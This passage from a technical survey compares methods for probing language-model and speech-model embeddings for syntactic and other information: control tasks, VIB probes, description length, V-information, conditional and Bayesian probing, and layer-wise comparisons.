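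Most of the extra capacity was unnecessary for tagging. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1 points. Weight decay also worked at the right setting. Dropout, the most common remedy at the time, did not help the MLPs on tagging.

Hewitt and Liang also found that the MLP often mislabeled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals. They suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them, so the category came from the probe rather than the embedding. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. In their view, the MLP gives a less misleading picture of the embedding because it makes fewer errors overall.

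Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task because it removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic problem, and a lookup table with no learned weights solves it as well as any method can. Choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorizing, although knowing a language includes memorizing many words. I would add that low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized its way to a good score, not that it did.

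A more damaging objection is that control accuracy may not reflect the probe alone, as Hewitt and Liang's reasoning requires. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) checked this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, and on a copy with randomly reset weights. They tested a linear probe, an MLP, and a prompting method that keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and learns a prefix that steers it towards the right tag.

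| Method | Trained GPT-2: tags | Trained GPT-2: control | Random GPT-2: tags | Random GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy drops by 13 to 67 points from one model to the other, so it doesn't depend only on the probe. The two ways of checking a probe also give conflicting results for prompting. It is the least selective method on the control task, but it learns the least from random vectors, barely beating a guess of the most common tag.

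In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, by contrast, the linear probe's control accuracy was higher with an untrained BiLSTM (75.7%) than with trained ELMo. That BiLSTM still received ELMo's trained spelling vectors, which probably kept the words easy to identify, whereas resetting GPT-2 scrambled its word vectors too. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from a given embedding, so selectivity is more useful for comparing two probes on one embedding than for comparing two embeddings.

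### Would a compression penalty make a probe more selective?

Li and Eisner report no control task, so what follows is a prediction. The answer depends on how one runs the test.

One option is to freeze an encoder trained on parsing and train a classifier to predict random tags from its codes. At β = 0.01, the codes no longer identify most English stems, so the classifier couldn't look up most words' tags, and control accuracy should be low. That would confirm that the codes have lost word identity, but it wouldn't measure what the encoder and parser could memorize if training rewarded it.

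Hewitt and Liang's definition requires training the whole probe on the control task, and the penalty should make little difference to that training. The encoder can identify the word, look up its rule and send only the rule. Three equally likely rules carry ln 3, or 1.10 nats, so at β = 0.01 the penalty is about 0.011 nats. Without the rule, the decoder's loss would be about 1.10 nats higher. Even if the rate were several times the true information, the penalty would be much smaller than that increase. The encoder memorizes the rules in its weights, before the bottleneck, and the penalty applies only to its output.

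Li and Eisner's context penalty doesn't help either. A random rule depends only on the word type, so the penalty doesn't apply to it, while information about context is penalized twice.

A VIB probe can reduce overfitting without being selective. Its noise discourages memorizing individual training sentences, but a probe can do well on a control task by memorizing word types, which also works on new sentences. Making a VIB probe selective would probably require a smaller encoder or stronger weight decay.

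### Is a linear probe the right limit?

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive a natural limit on probes from the fact that a model's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Under mild conditions, if two models always produce the same output scores, an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one model's final-layer vectors into the other's. A fair class of probes should therefore be able to make the same predictions after such a map. Lee and Kondor prove that if the class is also a finite-dimensional linear space, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree, where degree 1 gives linear probes.

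A linear probe can miss a simple property that is a product of two features. Subject–verb agreement is one such property, since a singular verb is right with a singular subject and wrong with a plural one. Lee and Kondor tested this on three small Pythia models, using the scores of linear probes on the subject and the verb as input. A linear combination of the scores reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple degree-2 combination reached 0.90 to 0.96, while an unrestricted degree-2 probe reached only 0.82 to 0.87 because it overfitted. The subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so the test shows how number features combine but not whether the model links a verb to its own subject.

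For dependency parsing, this suggests the bilinear probe is a reasonable weak decoder, since its score is a degree-2 polynomial in the two vectors. The VIB encoder can also absorb an affine change of coordinates into its first layer, and the information in its code does not depend on the input's coordinates. PCA is less robust, because stretching one coordinate can change which directions it keeps. But Lee and Kondor's proof holds exactly only for a model's final layer, and most probing for syntax uses earlier layers.

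### A preference for nearby words

Even a simple probe can score well just by favouring nearby words, because most dependency links are short. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in structural probes. A structural probe learns a linear map after which the squared distance between two words' vectors should match the number of links between them in the dependency tree. An algorithm then connects the words into the tree with the shortest total distance. The researchers also tested a variant, the polar probe, which uses angles to encode the direction and type of each link.

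Diego-Simón and colleagues trained both probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using the same English treebank as Li and Eisner. They then tested the probes on that treebank and on 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one property at a time.

The experiment varied the distance between subject and verb by putting adverbs between them, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Accuracy on the subject-verb link was about 0.4 lower when the verb was three words from its subject than when the two were adjacent. An adverb doesn't change who is moving, so the accuracy of a probe that had found an abstract subject relation should hardly have changed.

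The polar probe also makes errors when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tends to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". It makes more errors when the nearer noun also matches the verb in number. The problem was somewhat milder with BERT-large, which reads in both directions.

Deeply nested structures also lower accuracy. For words ten levels down the tree, the trained probes did about as well as the same tree-building algorithm run on the model's raw vectors. Distance seems to matter more than depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb are next to each other, and the probe finds that link more reliably than the outer ones. A word's predictability made little difference to accuracy.

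Both probes still recovered far more links than the raw vectors or a baseline that uses distance alone, so they extract some syntax. The experiment can't show where the bias comes from. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned it from training data dominated by links between adjacent words. The models might also encode syntax in a nonlinear form that these probes distort, or they might not encode the longer links properly.

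Nobody appears to have tested a VIB probe on these sentences. Its BiLSTM should help when adverbs separate a subject from its verb, since it can retain information about the subject until it reaches the verb, but that improvement would again come from the parser rather than the embedding. LAS counts every word equally, so a high average can hide poor results on the long links that best distinguish grammar from proximity.

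### Information that the model doesn't use

Even if a probe is weak, selective and good at long links, its score wouldn't show that the language model uses the structure. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares what a probe can recover with what a model answers on the same sentences.

The sentences came in pairs such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is the one leaving in the first sentence and John in the second. A model that always picks the noun nearest to "leave" gets "told" right and "promised" wrong. The 48 sentences were divided equally among English, Chinese and German, and between the two sentence types.

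For seven models, Lu and colleagues took three measurements of the same two-way choice:

- The model's behaviour is whether it gives the right name a higher probability when asked who is leaving, or when asked to choose a paraphrase.
- The readout applies the model's own output layer to the vectors at each earlier layer, with no extra training.
- The probe is a linear classifier trained on the vectors, scored at its best layer.

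In all seven models, the probe did at least as well as the readout, and the readout at least as well as the behaviour. On average, the probe scored 21 points higher than the behaviour. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest instruction-tuned model, answered only 25% of "promised" sentences correctly in the question format, well below chance, while the readout reached 66.7% and the probe 90.3%. The much larger Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase for 58.3% of these sentences, while the probe was right on all of them.

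Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a probe can learn that "promised" goes with the first noun without finding any relation between the words, and all eight German sentences of this type use the same verb. Lu and colleagues retested the probes on verbs absent from their training data. Accuracy on "promised" sentences dropped by at least 30 points in all six smaller models, including Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-0.6B's score of 90.3% may therefore reflect little more than the identity of the verb.

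The probe on Qwen3-14B passed this test, and most versions of it scored 88.9% to 94.4% on new verbs. But the model's behaviour here depends on how the question is asked. When Lu and colleagues presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, Qwen3-14B got 93.8% to 95.8% of the "promised" sentences right, which leaves no clear gap between what the model encodes and what it can use. Lu and colleagues say they ruled out the order of the options as an explanation, but the figures they cite come from the 0.6B model.

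Interventions give more direct evidence because they test whether changing the vectors changes the answer. Lu and colleagues tried two kinds. In the first, they pushed the vectors of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B forwards and backwards along the direction that the probe had identified, by up to five times the basic step. None of the model's 18 wrong answers on "promised" sentences became right, so the direction doesn't control the answer even though it predicts it.

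They also copied vectors from one sentence into another, a method called activation patching. They compared donor sentences the model had answered correctly with ones it had answered wrongly, so that the disturbance from the swap itself would cancel out.

| Model | Layer where the probe works best | Layer where patching helps most | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | +0.24 |
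| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18 to 20 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | +0.19 |

Patching helps most at or near the layer where the probe works best in the base models, but ten layers later in the instruction-tuned models. If this pattern holds beyond these four models, the layer with the highest probing score can be a poor guide to where a model uses the information. However, patching replaces the whole vector at three words, so something other than the identity of the person leaving could cause part of the effect.

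A similar test of the VIB probe would replace a word's layer-1 ELMo vector with another that has nearly the same code, run the rest of ELMo, and measure how much its word predictions change. If the predictions changed much less than after an equally large change to the vector that altered the code, ELMo would probably be using some of the information in the code.

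## How do other information measures answer the same question?

The VIB probe penalizes information in the code but not information stored in the encoder's and parser's weights. Other methods penalize the weights, or restrict the probe's type, complexity or amount of training data. These choices can change which embedding appears to contain more syntax.

### Penalizing the probe's weights

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a problem of sending a message. Alice has the embeddings of n words and their labels. Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe, the message would take

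−Σ log₂ p(y_i|x_i)

bits, which is the probe's loss added up over the dataset. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must send that too. The description length is the total for the labels and the probe. A rule that takes many weights to express makes the message long, even if it predicts every label correctly.

One way to send the probe is the variational code, which replaces each weight with a distribution over possible values:

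length = KL(b(w)‖a(w)) + E[−Σ log₂ p_w(y_i|x_i)]

Here a is a prior that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, b is the distribution that training produces, and both terms are in bits. If a weight can vary widely without harming the predictions, Alice can send it imprecisely and save bits. The formula resembles the VIB loss with the noise moved from the code to the weights, but it has no β to choose.

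The online code sends no weights. Alice sends the first block of labels with a uniform code, which treats every label as equally likely. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain after each block until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose there are 800 words and 16 possible tags, so a uniform code takes 4 bits per word. The table compares two imaginary embeddings, A and B. The tags are easier to learn from A.

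| Words in block | Words already sent | A: bits per word | A: total | B: bits per word | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 400 | 4 | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 3 | 300 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 1 | 400 |
| **800** | | | **1,000** | | **1,500** |

If both probes reached the same accuracy after training on all 800 words, B's code would still be 50% longer than A's.

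Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using part-of-speech tagging and its control task, which assigns each word type a random tag. They used about 950,000 English training words and Hewitt and Liang's two-layer MLP, which had shown low selectivity. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (thousand bits) | Online code (thousand bits) |
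|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags is 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. On layer 1, it is more than five times as long, although accuracy differs by only 5.6 points.

Training with the variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. In the probes of layer 1, the two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and shrank to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Including connections from the remaining inputs, this leaves roughly 40,000 weights for the real tags and 307,000 for the random ones.

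Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe settings on layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

Description length has less of an advantage in detecting whether a network has been trained. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and used a probe to predict the relation between two given words.

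| Input | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 80.9 | 158 |
| Layer 1, random weights | 90.3 | 103 |
| Layer 1, trained | 94.0 | 80 |

The random layer achieves 72% of the trained layer's gain in accuracy and 71% of its saving in bits, so by this comparison the two measures separate trained from untrained layers about equally well. Voita and Titov reach a more favourable conclusion by comparing compression ratios (the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the actual code). The random layer achieves only 54% of the trained layer's gain in this ratio.

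### Limiting the kind of probe

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on the class of functions that can read the embedding. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear classifiers. The V-entropy of the labels Y given the embeddings X is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−ln f(y|x)]

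H_V(Y) is the same quantity for probes that receive no input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The probe family V must include probes that ignore their input, so V-information can't be negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. Unlike mutual information, V-information from X to Y can differ from V-information from Y to X, because Y may be easier to predict from X than X is from Y.

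Computation can also increase V-information. In the subject–verb agreement example, suppose that the subject and the verb are each singular (coded as 1) or plural (coded as −1) with equal probability, independently of each other, and that the label is whether they agree. No linear classifier on the two numbers can achieve a lower average log loss than guessing, so the V-information is zero, although the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the product of the two numbers is added as a third input, it is 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. A linear classifier can then predict the label perfectly, so the V-information rises to 0.693 nats while the mutual information stays the same.

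The data-processing inequality rules out such a gain for mutual information because its predictor can be any function, including one that starts by computing the product. A restricted family of predictors may not include a useful first step, so a language model that performs that step makes the information more usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text but gives a reader without the key almost no usable information about that topic.

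V-information is also easier to estimate because the estimate doesn't require searching for patterns that no probe in the family could use. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, typically in proportion to 1/√N, provided the family is simple enough and its log-probabilities are bounded.

Li and Eisner's estimate H(Y) − D, where D is the parser's loss, is also a V-information estimate, with the code T as the input and the set of parsers they could have trained as the family V. The VIB probe adds a penalty on the information that goes into T.

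### Measuring what an embedding adds

A word's identity supplies most of the information about its part of speech, so researchers often subtract the score of a probe on fixed word vectors from the score of a probe on the embedding. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difference can be negative even when the embedding contains exactly what the fixed vectors lack. For example, an embedding might distinguish the noun "play" from the verb "play" but lose the word's identity, which would make it a poor basis for tagging by itself.

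Their solution is to train two probes from the same family. One receives the baseline vector B joined to the embedding X, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The second probe's loss minus the first's estimates

I_V(X→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

so the embedding has to supply only what the baseline is missing. With linear probes on ELMo's layer 1 and layer 0 as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues found 1.00 bits about a word's dependency relation and 0.22 bits about its part of speech. Simple subtraction gives 0.99 and 0.20, so the choice of method matters little there, though it matters more in deeper layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still builds on the conditional measure.

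"Beyond the baseline" means beyond what this family of probes can extract from the baseline. In the agreement example, let B be the two number features and X their product. B fully determines X, so the conditional mutual information is zero, but the conditional V-information for linear probes is 0.693 nats. A positive result can therefore mean that the embedding adds information from context, or that it makes information already in the baseline easier to use.

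Conditional probing with the VIB probe would compare two parsers, one given the codes from layers 0 and 1 together and the other given the layer-0 codes with zeros in place of the layer-1 codes. This comparison would be a better test of what context adds than the 2.9-point gap between the separate English parsers.

### Using the model's own architecture as the limit

V-information depends on which family of predictors is chosen. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes taking that family from the model being probed. To find out how much information a component of the model could extract, the paper uses a probe with exactly the same architecture as that component.

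They apply this to the attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. A head computes a score for words i and j from their vectors,

a_ij = (K x_i)ᵀ (Q x_j)

where K and Q are matrices of learned weights, and then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The probe learns its own K and Q, and makes the probability of a dependency tree proportional to the product of the weights on its links. Unlike Li and Eisner's parser, it has no BiLSTM to fill in missing context.

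Pimentel and colleagues estimate that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits about its unlabelled UD tree on average. At the best layer of each model, their probe extracted 28.0 bits from multilingual BERT (90%), and 27.7 from ALBERT (89%) and 25.5 from RoBERTa (82%), both variants of BERT. It extracted much less from an untrained transformer. When the researchers forced the probe's key and query matrices to be equal, as in a structural probe based on symmetric distances, the best result was only 23 bits.

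The percentages may be too high because the 31.2 bits come from a deep network that may have missed some of the information. The result also concerns only what a head could compute. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced the trained weights with those from BERT's own heads, no head produced trees that closely resembled the UD trees, though several heads might each use part of the syntax.

### Limiting the training data

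V-information assumes that one can find the best probe in the family, however much data this takes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead ask how much an observer could extract after seeing N labelled examples. Their Bayesian mutual information is

I(X→Y | d) = H(Y | d) − H(Y | X, d)

where d is the set of examples and each H is the observer's average loss on new data after learning from d.

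Bayesian information can be negative, because an observer with wrong beliefs may predict worse with the embedding than without it. For example, suppose an observer starts out believing that two unrelated fair coins match two times in three. Without seeing the first coin, the observer's average loss in predicting the second is 0.693 nats. After seeing it, the loss is 0.752 nats, so the Bayesian information is −0.059 nats, while the true mutual information is zero.

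With more data, the value approaches the mutual information if the observer's family of models includes the true distribution, and the V-information if it doesn't. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore report the whole learning curve. For four languages, they trained MLP probes at 50 sample sizes, from one example up to a full treebank. They used ordinary probes with weight decay because exact Bayesian learning isn't feasible for an MLP.

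With few English examples, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT gave negative information about dependency relations, while fastText's fixed word vectors gave positive information. The probes overfitted the large contextual vectors. With more data, ALBERT gave the most information in English. Random vectors, one for each word type, gradually approached fastText's result for parts of speech, as the theory predicts, because both kinds of vector identify the word.

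The online code is also shorter when a probe learns quickly, but it sums the learning curve into a single number. Pimentel and Cotterell object that this number grows without limit as the dataset grows. Dividing by the number of words would fix that, but the early blocks' share of the code length would then shrink as data was added, and the result would approach the probe's ordinary loss. A code length is therefore specific to the size of its dataset.

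### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the variational code depends on its prior, which a researcher could choose to favour one probe over another. They prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes on each embedding and keep those that no other probe beats on both measures. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it can serve as a summary score if complexity has an upper limit.

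"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" measures the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For other probes, it shuffles the labels and measures how accurately the probe can memorize the training set. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task, the labels don't stay the same for every occurrence of a word, so the probe has to memorize individual examples. A stricter version also shuffles the words, so the probe can't use sentence structure to help it memorize.

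Neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough by itself. Using accuracy alone turns the goal into building the best tagger, while using simplicity alone makes a one-hot code the best representation, because the simplest probes can use little except word identity.

On part-of-speech tagging and relation labelling, fastText sometimes scored higher than BERT even on the combined measure. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that these tasks are too easy, and found that contextual embeddings did much better on full dependency parsing. But even a hard task doesn't separate the embeddings well if the probe can reconstruct the context on its own, as Li and Eisner's parser can.

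The VIB trade-off curve is similar to a Pareto plot, but its horizontal axis shows the information in the code instead of complexity. A large network can produce a code with very little information, so a VIB probe can be near the low-information end of the VIB curve and far towards the complex end of a Pareto plot.

### Floors and ceilings

Even with a penalty or a limit, a probe's score needs something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best possible from everything the model received. The normalized score is

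U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

and Garg calls the denominator the headroom. A value of 0 means that the simple inputs could explain the score, and a value of 1 means that the probe recovered everything available.

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ. The probe predicts the total weight of the evidence from the transformer's vectors, and the baseline predicts it from the studies' reported variances. Scores are R², the share of the target's variance that a probe predicts.

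| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Different kind | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The raw score falls from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contain less information about the target. The ceiling falls too, and the probe recovers about the same share of the headroom. A conditional-probing score also drops, by about half. Either score alone could wrongly suggest that the vectors got worse.

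Garg then used surface features of the input to calculate floors for several published probes. The ceiling for these probes is 1.

| Target | Floor (accuracy) | Probe (accuracy) | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board, squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, trained on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
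| Age, gender, education and status of users | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | within the floor's margin of error |

In Othello, players flip each other's discs. A baseline that ignores flips and uses only who placed each disc is more accurate than a probe that scores 0.74, where chance is 0.46. A probe accuracy of 0.94 for user attributes also shows little about the model, because a classifier that uses only short strings from the conversation does as well.

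None of these probes concerns syntax. A floor for a parser has to leave out some information about the sentence. If the simple inputs include every word in order, they contain everything the model received, so in principle the floor equals the ceiling and there is no headroom. For relation labels, the floor could use the fixed vectors of a word and its head. The 55% reported earlier, the share of the uncertainty left by fastText about English relations that BERT removes, is a normalized score of this kind, with zero uncertainty as the ceiling.

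The estimates of the floor and the ceiling depend on how well the comparison models are trained. If either estimate is too low, the normalized score will be too high.

### Estimating trees from attention scores

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, avoid training a probe. They estimate mutual information and extract labelled trees directly from a language model's attention scores. The accompanying code, which ChristLBUPT published as *IPBP*, works in four steps:

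1. Run the language model on a treebank and record the attention scores between words for each head.
2. For each relation label, estimate how a head's scores are distributed over the word pairs with that label.
3. Calculate the mutual information between the labels and each head's scores.
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn the scores of a new sentence into label probabilities, and extract a tree from them.

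Suppose that 4% of word pairs are subject links, and that an attention head gives a high score to 60% of those pairs and to 5% of all others. By Bayes' rule, a pair with a high score then has a 0.024/(0.024 + 0.048), or one in three, chance of being a subject link. Knowing whether the score is high or low removes, on average, 0.041 of the 0.168 nats of uncertainty about whether a pair is a subject link, or about a quarter. One such head is weak evidence, but a model has many heads whose scores could be combined.

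The code's comparison methods include two that need no training (Probeless and IoU) and two that train neural networks. Each replaces the mutual information matrix with its own, and the tree extraction is unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested their method on several open language models and report that it is effective compared with these and other baselines.

The method trains no network, so its results can't come from a powerful probe that has learned to parse by itself. It still learns from labelled trees, though, because it uses them to estimate the distributions, and for a rare relation it has few examples to work with. It also captures less than an embedding probe might, because it uses only attention scores, and a word's vector may contain syntax that doesn't appear in any of them.

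### How the methods compare

| Method | What it penalizes or limits | What it reports | Is the estimate a bound? | Effect of a stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | information in the code | parsing score and rate | yes: the rate is too high, and the information about the parse too low | tighter bound, but the parser infers more structure itself |
| Description length | the probe's weights, or slow learning | bits needed to send the labels | yes: label entropy minus code length is at most the mutual information | shorter code only if better predictions outweigh the cost of learning them |
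| V-information | the family of probes | usable information | yes, for ordinary classifiers: at most the mutual information | rises towards the mutual information, which hides differences in ease of extraction |
| Conditional probing | the family of probes, with a baseline supplied | usable information beyond the baseline | no: it can exceed the conditional mutual information | leaves less credit for making the baseline easier to use |
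| Bayesian mutual information | the number of examples | a learning curve | at most the mutual information under a mild condition; can be negative | may overfit small samples, but can extract more from large ones |
| Pareto probing | nothing: it plots complexity separately | the frontier of accuracy and complexity | no | higher accuracy counts only alongside the added complexity |
| Architectural bottleneck | the probe's architecture | information that a component could extract | at most the mutual information | not applicable: the component fixes the probe's strength |
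| Floors and ceilings | nothing: it rescales the score | share of the headroom recovered | no: errors in the floor or ceiling can inflate it | can raise the floor and ceiling as well as the score |
| Liu and colleagues | the input, to attention scores | mutual information and labelled trees | no guaranteed direction of error | not applicable: there is no trained network |

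## Which layers hold syntax?

Li and Eisner trained separate VIB probes on each of ELMo's three layers. Averaged over nine languages, the LAS is 81.8% for layer 0, 82.6% for layer 1 and 80.7% for layer 2. The discrete tags vary even less, keeping 72.4%, 71.9% and 71.3% of the part-of-speech information, in the same order. By these averages, layer 0, which uses only a word's spelling, holds about as much syntax as the layers that use the whole sentence.

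Layer 0 scores so well because the parser's BiLSTM supplies much of the context that the layer lacks. A word's identity largely determines its part of speech, which helps explain why the tags keep about the same amount of information at every depth. The gaps between layers also depend on what comes between the embedding and the parser.

| LAS | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, uncompressed | 74.5 | 82.4 | 79.8 |
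| English, MLP | 80.1 | 83.9 | 83.4 |
| English, VIB | 82.2 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| Other eight languages, uncompressed | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Other eight languages, VIB | 81.7 | 82.3 | 80.3 |

In English, layer 1 scores 7.9 points higher than layer 0 without compression, 3.8 higher with the MLP and 2.9 higher with VIB. More than half of the original gap therefore arose because the parser had difficulty using the raw layer-0 vectors, not because those vectors lacked information.

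English is also the only language in which the uncompressed contextual layers have a large advantage. Li and Eisner took the English ELMo model from the AllenNLP library and the other eight from Che and colleagues, who had entered a 2018 UD parsing competition. English therefore differs from the rest in both language and model, so either could contribute to the difference in results. The score for English layer 0 is unusually low, at 5.3 points below the average of the other eight. VIB raises it by 7.7 points, compared with 1.9 for the others, so the English layer-0 vectors may simply be in a form that suits the parser badly.

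The drop at layer 2 is weak evidence that the layer holds less syntax. Almost all of it comes from Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Italian, where the VIB score falls by 2.8 to 4.9 points between layers 1 and 2. In the other five languages, the average falls from 82.6 to 82.2. If layer 2 had lost syntax in those four languages, the uncompressed parser and the MLP should have done worse too, but neither loses as much as a point in any of them. A VIB probe with a very small β can behave almost like the MLP, so a badly chosen β or a poor training run is a likelier cause. Li and Eisner mention tuning β for each language, but not for each layer.

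### Comparing layers fairly

A layer-by-layer VIB study needs a new encoder, parser and reference distribution for every layer, because a probe trained on one layer would not fit the coordinates of another. The researcher then has to decide what to hold constant across layers.

One option is to use the same β for every layer. The penalty per nat is then the same, but the probes may keep different amounts of information. Suppose that at β = 0.001 the code from layer A has a rate of 20 nats and a LAS of 84%, while the code from layer B has a rate of 30 nats and a LAS of 85%. Layer B's higher score might mean that it contains more syntax, or only that its probe kept more information of every kind.

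Alternatively, one can compare the layers at the same rate. This requires several values of β for each layer to plot LAS against rate. One can then compare the two curves at, say, 20 nats. If layer B's LAS is 83% there, layer A is better at that rate. If the curves cross, the ranking of the layers depends on the rate.

Comparing layers at equal rate is usually more informative, but the error in the rate may differ between layers, which would make some seem to need more information than they do. Discrete tags limit this problem, and several training runs per setting would show how much of a gap between layers is due to chance.

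Both β and the rate vary across Li and Eisner's table. They chose β for its accuracy on development data, which makes sense for building a good parser but not for finding where the syntax is.

### A worked example from speech

Speech models show more clearly what a bottleneck can add to a comparison of layers. *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2024) separates what a speaker says from how the speaker sounds. It uses frozen models, mainly HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, which learn from raw audio by filling in masked stretches and produce a vector for each short frame of sound.

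In the first stage, a VIB encoder compresses each frame's vector into 128 numbers, and a linear decoder learns to transcribe the speech from them. In the second, the researchers freeze this text code and train another VIB encoder to help predict the speaker's emotion or identity. A second decoder receives both codes, so repeating the text in the new code would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. The new code should therefore keep only the acoustic information that the task needs.

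During training, β rises steadily from 0.1 to 1. When Mohebbi and colleagues held it at 0.1 or 0.3, the two codes still overlapped, and at 0.5 or more, training broke down. The gradual increase lets the encoder find useful features before the compression becomes severe. These values aren't comparable with Li and Eisner's, whose code was almost empty at β = 1. The studies use different task losses and may average them over different units, and either difference changes how strongly a given β compresses the code.

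New probes then tested what the codes contained. These are the results for the smaller Wav2Vec2 model. A lower word error rate means a better transcription.

| Input to the new probe | Word error rate | Speaker's gender (accuracy) | Speaker's identity (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Text code | 48% | 55% | 7% |
| Text code trained without the penalty | 34% | 91% | 90% |
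| Chance | 100% | 50% | 4% |

Across all eight models, the accuracy of predicting gender from the text code was between 51% and 56%. Without the penalty, the output of an encoder trained only to transcribe speech still contained information about the speaker's gender and identity, although neither was useful for transcription, because training on a task doesn't by itself make an encoder discard information the task doesn't need.

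Without the penalty, the word error rate for transcription in this test falls from 48% to 34%. That is a substantial improvement, though Mohebbi and colleagues describe the gain in raw performance as marginal. The clean separation therefore comes with a real loss of accuracy.

Both stages were also repeated on each layer separately. In HuBERT, transcription keeps improving with depth. In Wav2Vec2, it is best in the middle layers, and the last layers are unusable. In a version of Wav2Vec2 fine-tuned on transcribed speech, transcription instead improves sharply in the last layers. Emotion recognition is best in the middle layers of these models, and in the fine-tuned one it declines towards the end.

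An ordinary probe would show only that decline. The separate codes show that, in the last layers of the fine-tuned model, the acoustic code contributes much less to recognizing emotion and the text code contributes more. Fine-tuning seems to have replaced information about the voice with information about the words.

Mohebbi and colleagues do not report rates, so some of the differences between layers could reflect different amounts of compression. Their experiment also concerns transcription, not grammar, but the same design would suit syntax well. The first code could hold what layer 0 reveals about each word. The second could compress a deeper layer to predict the parse with the first code supplied, so it would not need to repeat the word's identity.

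### Where BERT's accuracy peaks and where it grows

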